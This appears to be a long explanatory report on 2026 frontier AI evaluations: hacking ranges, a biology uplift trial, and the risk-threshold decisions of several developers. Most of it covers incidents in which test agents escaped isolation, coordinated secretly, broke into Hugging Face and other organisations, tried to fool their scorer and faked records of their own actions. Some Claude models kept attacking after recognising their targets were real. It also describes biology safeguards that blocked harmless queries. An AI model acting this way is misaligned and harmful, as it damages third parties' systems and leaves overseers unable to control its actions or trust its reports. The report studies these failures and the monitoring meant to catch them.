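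AISI had already written in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It worked with the American security firm SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, which simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security, reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in the earlier ranges, but it planted none in Zero Energy. According to the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose was to test whether models can discover and exploit a route by themselves.

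AISI tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt, though AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have helped. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a rapid advance since April.

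| Model | Range | Runs completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | not given | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | not given | not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | not given | not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | not given | not given |
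| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row do not establish that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty, since $0.78^{12} \approx 0.05$. Even a 78% success rate would be a large increase from that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only four months before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

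The times and costs in the table come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Many headlines instead used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long. Some coverage also compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this doesn't show how long human attackers would need, because it compares passing a test with building one.

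Zero Energy can no longer rank models by whether they succeed, but it can still measure how much time and money they need. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 36% of the time and 39% of the money its predecessor did. For an attacker with many targets, those savings could matter as much as a higher success rate.

### What a completed run shows

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. The results therefore describe what the models could do for someone who had got past those protections, rather than for an ordinary subscriber.

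AISI also misconfigured the network, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The models still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began like an attacker who already has a foothold. This makes the result weaker evidence that a model can break in from outside, but matters less for judging what a model can do once inside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

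The network was easier to attack than many real ones in other ways. Its machines ran automated protection, but no security team watched for or responded to alarms. AISI turned off one of Windows' built-in defences because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent security updates. The network had no cloud services or real users. AISI points out that the network's small size gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search.

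The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these limits. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, examined GPT-6 Astra separately in September. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on evasion, or avoiding detection, up from 51%. Zero Energy gave the models little reason to hide, so it barely tested evasion, which had hardly improved. A company with an alert security team could be a much harder target, but many small organisations have nobody monitoring their networks at night.

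Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Less than three months later, AISI reported that the same model had taken over a hardened network in every completed run. Both findings may be right, because the targets differed and AISI's mistake made its target easier. Still, anyone who relied on Irregular's September finding would have underestimated a model that was already on sale.

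Some of the test's limits make it understate the danger. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve them. AISI also didn't measure uplift, meaning how much more a human attacker could do with the model than without it. The result is strong evidence that these models can take over a fairly well-protected but unwatched network once they have a foothold, but weak evidence about networks that people actively defend.

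### How long a hacking test lasts

In December 2025 AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 AISI revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. By the time it published the revision that spring, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

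Like METR, AISI calculates time horizons, in this case at an 80% success rate. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

The February estimate does not depend on any single model. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one is left out, and AISI calculates a similar 4.2 months from METR's software tasks. The long end of the scale is much less reliable. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and solved the sixth whenever AISI removed the 2.5-million-token limit. That limit is a fortieth of what AISI allows on its ranges. AISI keeps it low to compare new models with old ones, and admits that this understates what models can do. Without the limit,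 models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a task length for them.

Suppose that designers build a test whose hardest task is eight times longer than today's models can manage. Since $8 = 2^3$, models will reach it after three doublings. That takes 24 months if task length doubles every eight months, but only 12 months if it doubles every four. The designers also lose the time they spend building the test. If $k$ is how many times longer the hardest task is than what models can manage when work begins, $T$ is the doubling time and $b$ is the building time, the test's useful life is

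$$L = T \log_2 k - b$$

Given Zero Energy's five-month building time, the useful life is 19 months at the slower rate and seven months at the faster one. At the faster rate, a less ambitious test, whose hardest task was only twice as long as those models can manage, would be out of date a month before it was ready.

Designers could make the tests harder, but the difficulty they need grows quickly. To get 19 months of use when task length doubles every four months, their hardest task would have to be 64 times longer than models can manage, instead of eight times. If models can do 12-hour tasks, that task would take 768 hours, or about 19 working weeks. Designers would then have to either pay experts to work on it for that long or guess how long it takes.

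Zero Energy did worse than this arithmetic would predict, because a model beat it the first time AISI used it. The set-up error may explain part of that. AISI has had to raise its forecasts repeatedly this year, and it sees no sign that progress is slowing.

Other tests have also become too easy. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that agents from the security firm Armadin had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. According to Stanford's yearly AI Index, which the article also quotes, evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

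A high score may also partly reflect training on the test. Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, told the news site Axios that companies may have done this if every model gets 95%. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The gap suggests that familiarity with the old flaws inflated the first score, although the new flaws may also have been harder. Rebuilding the test made it useful again, but someone would have to keep replacing the flaws as they aged.

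### Days instead of weeks

Even a good test can't help before a release unless evaluators have time to run it. In July 2026, some evaluators told Axios that they had far less time with new models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* adds that researchers often share one connection to a model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit.

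Zero Energy gives an idea of how much such limits can slow testing. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. At the median speed, twelve runs one after another would have taken nearly eight days, so AISI must have run several at once. A tester whose connection allowed only one run at a time could not have finished in that period. With the slower GPT-6 Astra, twelve consecutive runs would have taken about three weeks.

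Evaluators also complained about rising computing bills, because longer tests use more of a model's time. AISI's twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 each in model usage, or about $2,000 in total, but realistic test material can cost far more. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious flaws that nobody had published. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost up to a million dollars, and each would lose its value for the test once someone published it. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet, which would mean testing it on other people's systems.

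Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said most of these problems arise because companies give outsiders access to unreleased models voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". A tester who demands another month or publishes an embarrassing result may get no access to the next model. Chan blamed this arrangement for the short testing periods, the limited access and even the expensive benchmarks. His explanation is convincing for time and access, because a law could require both. But a law would not make unpublished flaws cheaper or stop models from recognising tests, which Chan also listed among the difficulties.

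Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, wants outside testing to start while a model is still in training. Checks just before release come too late to prevent harm that a model causes while only its developer is using it, as when OpenAI's models breached the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing that July.

### The decisions that followed

Despite all this, assessment worked better for hacking than for social media. AISI noticed the jump in April, said publicly that its existing ranges would soon be too easy, and had a harder one ready within the year. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's public release. AISI's findings support OpenAI's formal rating of the model's hacking risk as "Critical".

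Critical is the top level of OpenAI's risk framework. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy provides evidence on the second criterion. OpenAI had said in August, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, that it could not rule out the Critical level for that model, and a government body later confirmed the danger.

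OpenAI released both models, but with stronger protections because they had received the highest rating in its framework. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky. It tightened the safeguards again for GPT-6.2 Astra and kept a more permissive version for security professionals it had vetted.

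It is harder to judge whether those terms are strict enough. If each attempt to trick GPT-6 Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's monitoring may catch a persistent user before the tenth. AISI's December results can't show whether the terms are strict enough, because AISI had switched the safeguards off.

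AISI's test probably had little influence on the release. The test ended on 13 November, four days before OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which included the Critical rating. OpenAI had been strengthening its safeguards since at least the summer, based on its own evaluations. For GPT-6 Astra, AISI published its finding almost three months after the model's release.

The public finding was more useful to network defenders. On the day AISI published it, the NCSC warned organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the risk had changed for all of them. It advised them to reassess their position and expose fewer systems to the internet. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency also wants security updates installed within hours. The government has also begun trying frontier models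 in its own cyber defence, as *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes.

That advice seems to have come before most criminals had comparable tools. On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used widely available hacking software with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and they exploited no new weaknesses.

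How long this lead lasts depends largely on open-weight models. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found in July that the best of them matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months earlier for most of 2025. If the same gap holds for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability will arrive between January and April 2027.

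## A biology trial that tested last year's models

A test of whether AI helps beginners do dangerous biology takes months, unlike a hacking test, because researchers have to put people in a laboratory and see what they can do. The largest public trial of this kind ran in the summer of 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. By then, all three companies whose models it tested had released newer ones.

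### Why written tests cannot settle the question

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to an article for METR (2026) by a co-author of the trial. Earlier models' poor scores had been reassuring, because a model that knew less than an expert was unlikely to replace one. High scores are harder to interpret, because a beginner using a knowledgeable model may still not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Laboratory work also takes skills that people learn mostly by watching and practising, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

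The important quantity for risk assessment is uplift, or how much a model improves people's performance on a task. AISI did not measure it in its hacking test. Measuring uplift requires comparing two similar groups of people, only one of which has a model's help. The type of task matters too. Scale Labs and its partners gave novices biosecurity tasks that were done on a computer and required no manual skill. Novices with AI consistently beat those with only the internet, and on several benchmarks they beat trained experts.

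### 153 beginners in a laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. All of them could use the internet. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to also have access to any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and blocked AI tools for the other 76. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. As in AISI's hacking test, the models ran without their usual filters.

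For eight weeks, the participants worked alone for four hours a day on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless. The researchers gave the participants goals but no instructions, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

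Four people with AI managed this, and five without it. The ratio of the two success rates is

$$\frac{4/77}{5/76} \approx 0.79$$

with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

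The P-value is the probability of getting a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when its P-value is below 0.05.

Most of the secondary results favoured AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the four main laboratory tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they pooled all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%.

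A modest benefit is therefore likely but not established. The cell result is significant only among people who attended regularly, and Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without correcting for how many they tested. They also chose the pooled analysis after learning that few people had finished.

The chat records suggest why AI did not help more. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Four in ten of them never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

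### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

The main interval is so wide that the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, so one or two more successes in either group would have changed the ratio a lot.

Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed. They chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. If AI doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would detect the effect only 36% of the time, by their own calculation. By the usual approximation, detecting it 80% of the time would take more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as they had. Such an increase would be serious even if most people still failed, because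 it would nearly double the number of people who can do something dangerous.

The trial is much better evidence against a large effect. Biology experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with AI would succeed. At that rate, about 21 of the 77 would have finished, and a result as low as four would have been extremely unlikely. The co-author who wrote for METR says several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result.

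The trial differed from a real attempt in ways that made the participants' work easier in some respects and harder in others. They had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask another person for help. The METR article concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the danger.

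The trial also included only novices, so it provides little evidence about how much AI helps scientists. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

### Nine months and three releases

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the most capable models in the trial, in May 2025, about a month before the first session. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended, so the results mostly reflect the models available in early summer.

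| Date | Stage of the trial | Newest Claude Opus model |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2025 | First session | Opus 4 |
| 22 August 2025 | Last session | Opus 4.1 |
| 18 February 2026 | Paper appears | Opus 4.6 |
| December 2026 | Almost ten months after the paper | Opus 5.5 |

The assessment lag was nine months, measured from the release of Opus 4. In that time Anthropic had released Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6, so the lag was also three model generations if each new Opus counts as one. Google had moved from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI from o3 to GPT-5.3-Codex. Anyone who cites the trial now as evidence about current AI is relying on models about a year and a half old.

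Of the nine-month delay, about one month passed before the trial began, two in the laboratory, and six between the last session and the paper. Faster analysis and publication could therefore have removed most of the delay. Preparation took even longer, with a team of four working on the trial for more than a year. The METR article puts the cost at $1.9 million, which is within the range for leading written biology tests, and argues that skilled staff are harder to find than money.

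The 6.6% success rate without AI will go out of date more slowly than the rest of the result because it does not depend on any model. Experts had disagreed about that figure before the trial, and researchers who run the next trial can compare their results with it.

### Safeguards before proof

Without waiting for the trial, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 at its release in May 2025 than it had to any earlier model, as it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company's policy requires these safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, or when the company has not determined that the model is far enough below that level. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them. It released a companion model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older, looser standard.

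The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers as they appear and block a narrow class of help with weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found ways around them. To make the model harder to steal, the company introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how quickly data could leave its systems.

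This is a sensible way to handle the evidence dilemma, because a company can loosen a filter if the danger turns out to be small. The METR article recommends the same order. Safeguards take months to develop, so a company that starts work on them only after a trial finds a danger will be late. The trial doesn't show that Anthropic's caution was unnecessary, because the interval around its main estimate includes a large effect, and Anthropic was already selling a more capable model when the result came out.

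Precautions can keep people from getting answers to harmless questions. Anthropic later explained that it had deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August it cut blocks by about 85%, but still barred work with both peaceful and dangerous uses, such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic could correct this mistake within about two months because it controlled the servers the model ran on.

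### Two thresholds and who applies them

Anthropic now assesses its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

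In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, though it admitted that it was hard to be sure, and judged that the model had not reached CB-2. It made the same two judgements about Opus 5.5 three weeks later in that model's *System Card* (2026). The company had been less confident in June, when it called its decision that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

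The evidence on CB-2 for Mythos 5.1 was mixed. Experts developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates worked with AI specialists on protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the general microbiologists' plans, and the best general microbiology team beat one plant-disease team on every measure.

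Anthropic gave more weight to the model's faults than to that exercise, which could suggest that the model was already replacing scarce expertise. The model rarely had new ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only experts would catch. Anthropic also restricted access to the most sensitive biology, as it had done for Mythos 5, so the safeguards did not depend entirely on this close decision.

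The arrangement's weakness is that the company makes nearly all the important choices. Anthropic wrote the thresholds, assembled the panels and decided what their ratings meant. It also revised the threshold for new weapons during 2026, as its *Risk Report* (2026) shows. Anthropic has been cautious about biology so far, sometimes to the disadvantage of its customers. But a company under more commercial pressure could look at the same mixed ratings and relax its safeguards.

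### Catching a sudden jump

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, had not reached CB-2, but he objects to the method. Each model does a little better than the last, and Anthropic decides from an overall impression whether it has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz expects a sudden jump at some point, perhaps because someone finds a way around the models' usual failures, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

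He also asks what score would have led Anthropic to a different decision. This matters because a company that has not fixed that score beforehand could justify either decision when results are mixed, as they were for Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work that teams did with it in 16 hours. The figure for Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days. Yet no team's plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

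Anthropic could answer part of the objection by publishing, before each round of tests, which results would lead it to declare that a threshold had been crossed. Regular trials would answer more of it. The METR article proposes a large trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. If AI raised beginners' success rate by 15 percentage points, a trial the size of the 2025 one would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Measuring progress through the individual steps might reveal a change earlier, since many more people get partway than finish.

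Those trials would also need to include older models with new tools, because a jump from better ways of using AI would not coincide with a release. Trials with novices cannot settle CB-2, which concerns expert teams. The METR article calls for pilot studies with experts now, but warns that experts are harder to recruit and that success in new research is harder to define.

Trials every six months would still find some jumps in capability only after people had started using the model. The METR article accepts that delay where the chance of misuse is low and the company can tighten its safeguards afterwards. A company cannot do that once it has released an open-weight model, so the trial would have to come before the release.

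## The July 2026 breach that happened during safety testing

Testing a model before release protects the public only if the model does no harm during the tests. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face shut the agents out a week before OpenAI realised they were OpenAI's.

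### From a hacking test to a real attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that researchers had published in May. Each task includes a description of a software flaw that the model must use to retrieve a hidden flag. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve that way, but the agents were told that no other method would count. OpenAI turned off many of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It then started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access.

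Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later reconstructed what happened. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. One found that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared internal system, and others soon answered. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so hundreds of them began looking for ways to fool the check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how flags were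 obtained, and the agents could have received full marks for the ones they already had.

The impossible tasks seem to have been a major cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and login details for internal systems. By late July, OpenAI (2026) had found that the agents also got into four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Agents turned to OpenAI's own network from that day, and by 19 July they had administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

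OpenAI could have noticed much earlier. An agent in training left the first note for other agents on 12 May, and later that month an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared system. Security staff repaired it, incidentally erasing the messages, and testing resumed. The people leading the repair did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

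The public first heard of the breach on 16 July from Hugging Face, which did not yet know whose model was responsible. An alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and staff connected it to the breach the next day. The company admitted its part on 21 July, about eight weeks after OpenAI employees first saw warning signs.

### What METR's investigation could establish

Wijk and colleagues reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the agents active on the message board took part. Some sacrificed their own tasks to gather information for the others.

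Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and a few refused to join. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as permission. A test of a single agent would not have revealed this weakness.

The investigators also found that agents had faked some records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the fakes they found were small trials, apparently meant to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. But assessors rely on the same records to find out what a model did, so more skilful fakes could undermine most of their methods.

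The investigation had serious limits, which Wijk and colleagues describe. They spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not run the research model themselves. They had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to do most of the reading. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits. They noticed that Sol made mistakes and uncritically adopted the agents' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

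The investigation's agreed scope did not cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigation is good evidence of what happened between 7 and 13 July, but these omissions mean it provides little evidence of how likely a worse incident is.

OpenAI's answer to the last question is that one training run that contributed to the research model rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. OpenAI also trains some agents to work in groups, and it believes they carried this habit over to tasks they were meant to do alone. The explanation is plausible, but METR's investigators did not check it, and OpenAI removed some details of the model's training and use from METR's report.

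### The cases that followed

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations during hacking tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the intrusion.

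| Who was testing or developing the models | When it happened | When the public learned | What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April to July | 30 July | Models broke into three organisations | Anthropic reviewed 141,006 old test runs |
| AISI | 25 to 28 July | 4 August | Agents made unsuccessful attempts against real people and organisations | AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers |
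| Meta | not given | 5 August | A model broke into one company | not given |
| Google | May | 18 September | A model broke into three companies | The outside tester told Google in late July |

Anthropic's cases are the clearest example of harm that was found only because a company went back to look for it. The break-ins involved six of 141,006 runs. Someone who read a thousand runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six.

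Google's cases may have surfaced for the same reason. Irregular, the firm that later examined GPT-6 Astra, supplied the tests in both Google's and Anthropic's incidents. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July, and that Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. In Google's tests, as in one of Anthropic's, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google did not think it needed to tell the public and confirmed the break-ins only when The Wall Street Journal wrote about them, about seven weeks after Google learned of them.

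Meta also blamed a configuration error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The company told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full account. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. There were 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts, according to AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026). On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026).

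These cases were less severe than the one at Hugging Face, and most had a different cause. OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws to get out, while Anthropic's models used a connection that someone had left open. Anthropic therefore regards its incidents mainly as operational failures rather than alignment failures, meaning that the models were trying to do what their testers had asked.

That description fits some of the cases better than others. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real, but continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 first reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock showed 2026. The package it published ran on 15 real systems. Only Anthropic's newest model stopped once it concluded that its target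 was real, but by then it had already broken in. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign of improvement but warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

Mythos 5 attacked real systems while mistaking the situation for a test, which reverses the usual worry about evaluation awareness.

### When the harm comes before release

Testing a model before deciding whether to release it makes sense if the public is safe until release. But a hacking test gives a model of unknown ability a goal it can pursue by attacking computer systems, and testers turn off its safeguards to see everything it can do. If the test environment is poorly isolated, the model may be more dangerous during testing than after release.

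OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the attack, so a rule requiring a safety assessment before every public release would not have covered the model.

Soon after the breach, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research concluded in a post quoted by Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He therefore wants outside testing to begin during training.

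Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI testing centre, compares AI testing with testing in chip manufacturing. A manufacturer who measures a wafer at every step can see which step went wrong while there is still time to act, whereas testing only the finished wafer shows just that it failed. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls most current AI testing an end-of-line test and says the centre's mistake in 2023 was not putting its own teams inside the companies. These embedded evaluators would have much the same access as employees.

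When OpenAI reviewed the training run, it found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more common as training went on. An outside team tracking those two rates could have raised the alarm in May or June, before the agents attacked anyone.

However, an OpenAI team saw some of this in May, and the later tests still went ahead. An embedded evaluator would need both access to the data and a direct route to someone with the power to halt a run. Earlier testing also creates risks, because every test of a dangerous ability needs a secure place to run. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, supports earlier tests, tighter isolation and monitoring, but doubts that they solve the underlying problem, since it is hard for people to contain something much smarter than they are.

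Continuous monitoring may therefore be more useful than extra rounds of testing. OpenAI had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the incident. Even so, using the basic method would have required no new science.

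### Who had predicted it

The breach surprised OpenAI, even though it ran the test to learn what its models could do. But people had predicted this general kind of failure, and some had already seen small examples, so the surprise may not mean that nobody can understand AI's risks beforehand.

OpenAI reported in 2024 that the target in one hacking test had failed to start, and its o1 model got the flag anyway by exploiting a gap in the test set-up. In January 2025 METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing just before release was not enough. The Decoder reported that by July 2026 METR had documented dozens of cases, across all the major AI companies, in which agents had acted against their developers' or users' intentions.

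Models had cheated even earlier. In its report on the incident, OpenAI describes a model from about a decade ago that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race.

No one could tell from these warnings when a serious breach would happen, which company it would hit or how it would unfold. The agents also cooperated on a far larger scale than in the earlier examples. OpenAI had tested the barriers around its agents but did not know about the flaws the agents used. A more detailed forecast might have been impossible, but OpenAI did not need one to monitor the tests, or to check that tasks were possible before giving them to agents that rarely gave up. As at Meta, people inside the company already had much of the useful knowledge. Meta ignored warnings for years when acting on them would have cost it money, whereas OpenAI seems mostly to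 have failed to pass warnings on for a few weeks.

### What the warning changed

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It did fairly little harm, at least to anyone other than Hugging Face, but this was partly luck. The agents were trying to get a better test score, and most of what they could reach was of no use for that. Many of them, including the main coordinators, also went silent at the same moment in the early hours of 12 July, before anyone had stopped the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some unrelated process probably shut them down. Hugging Face did not lock out the rest until the following day.

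The warning did lead to changes, most of them within weeks:

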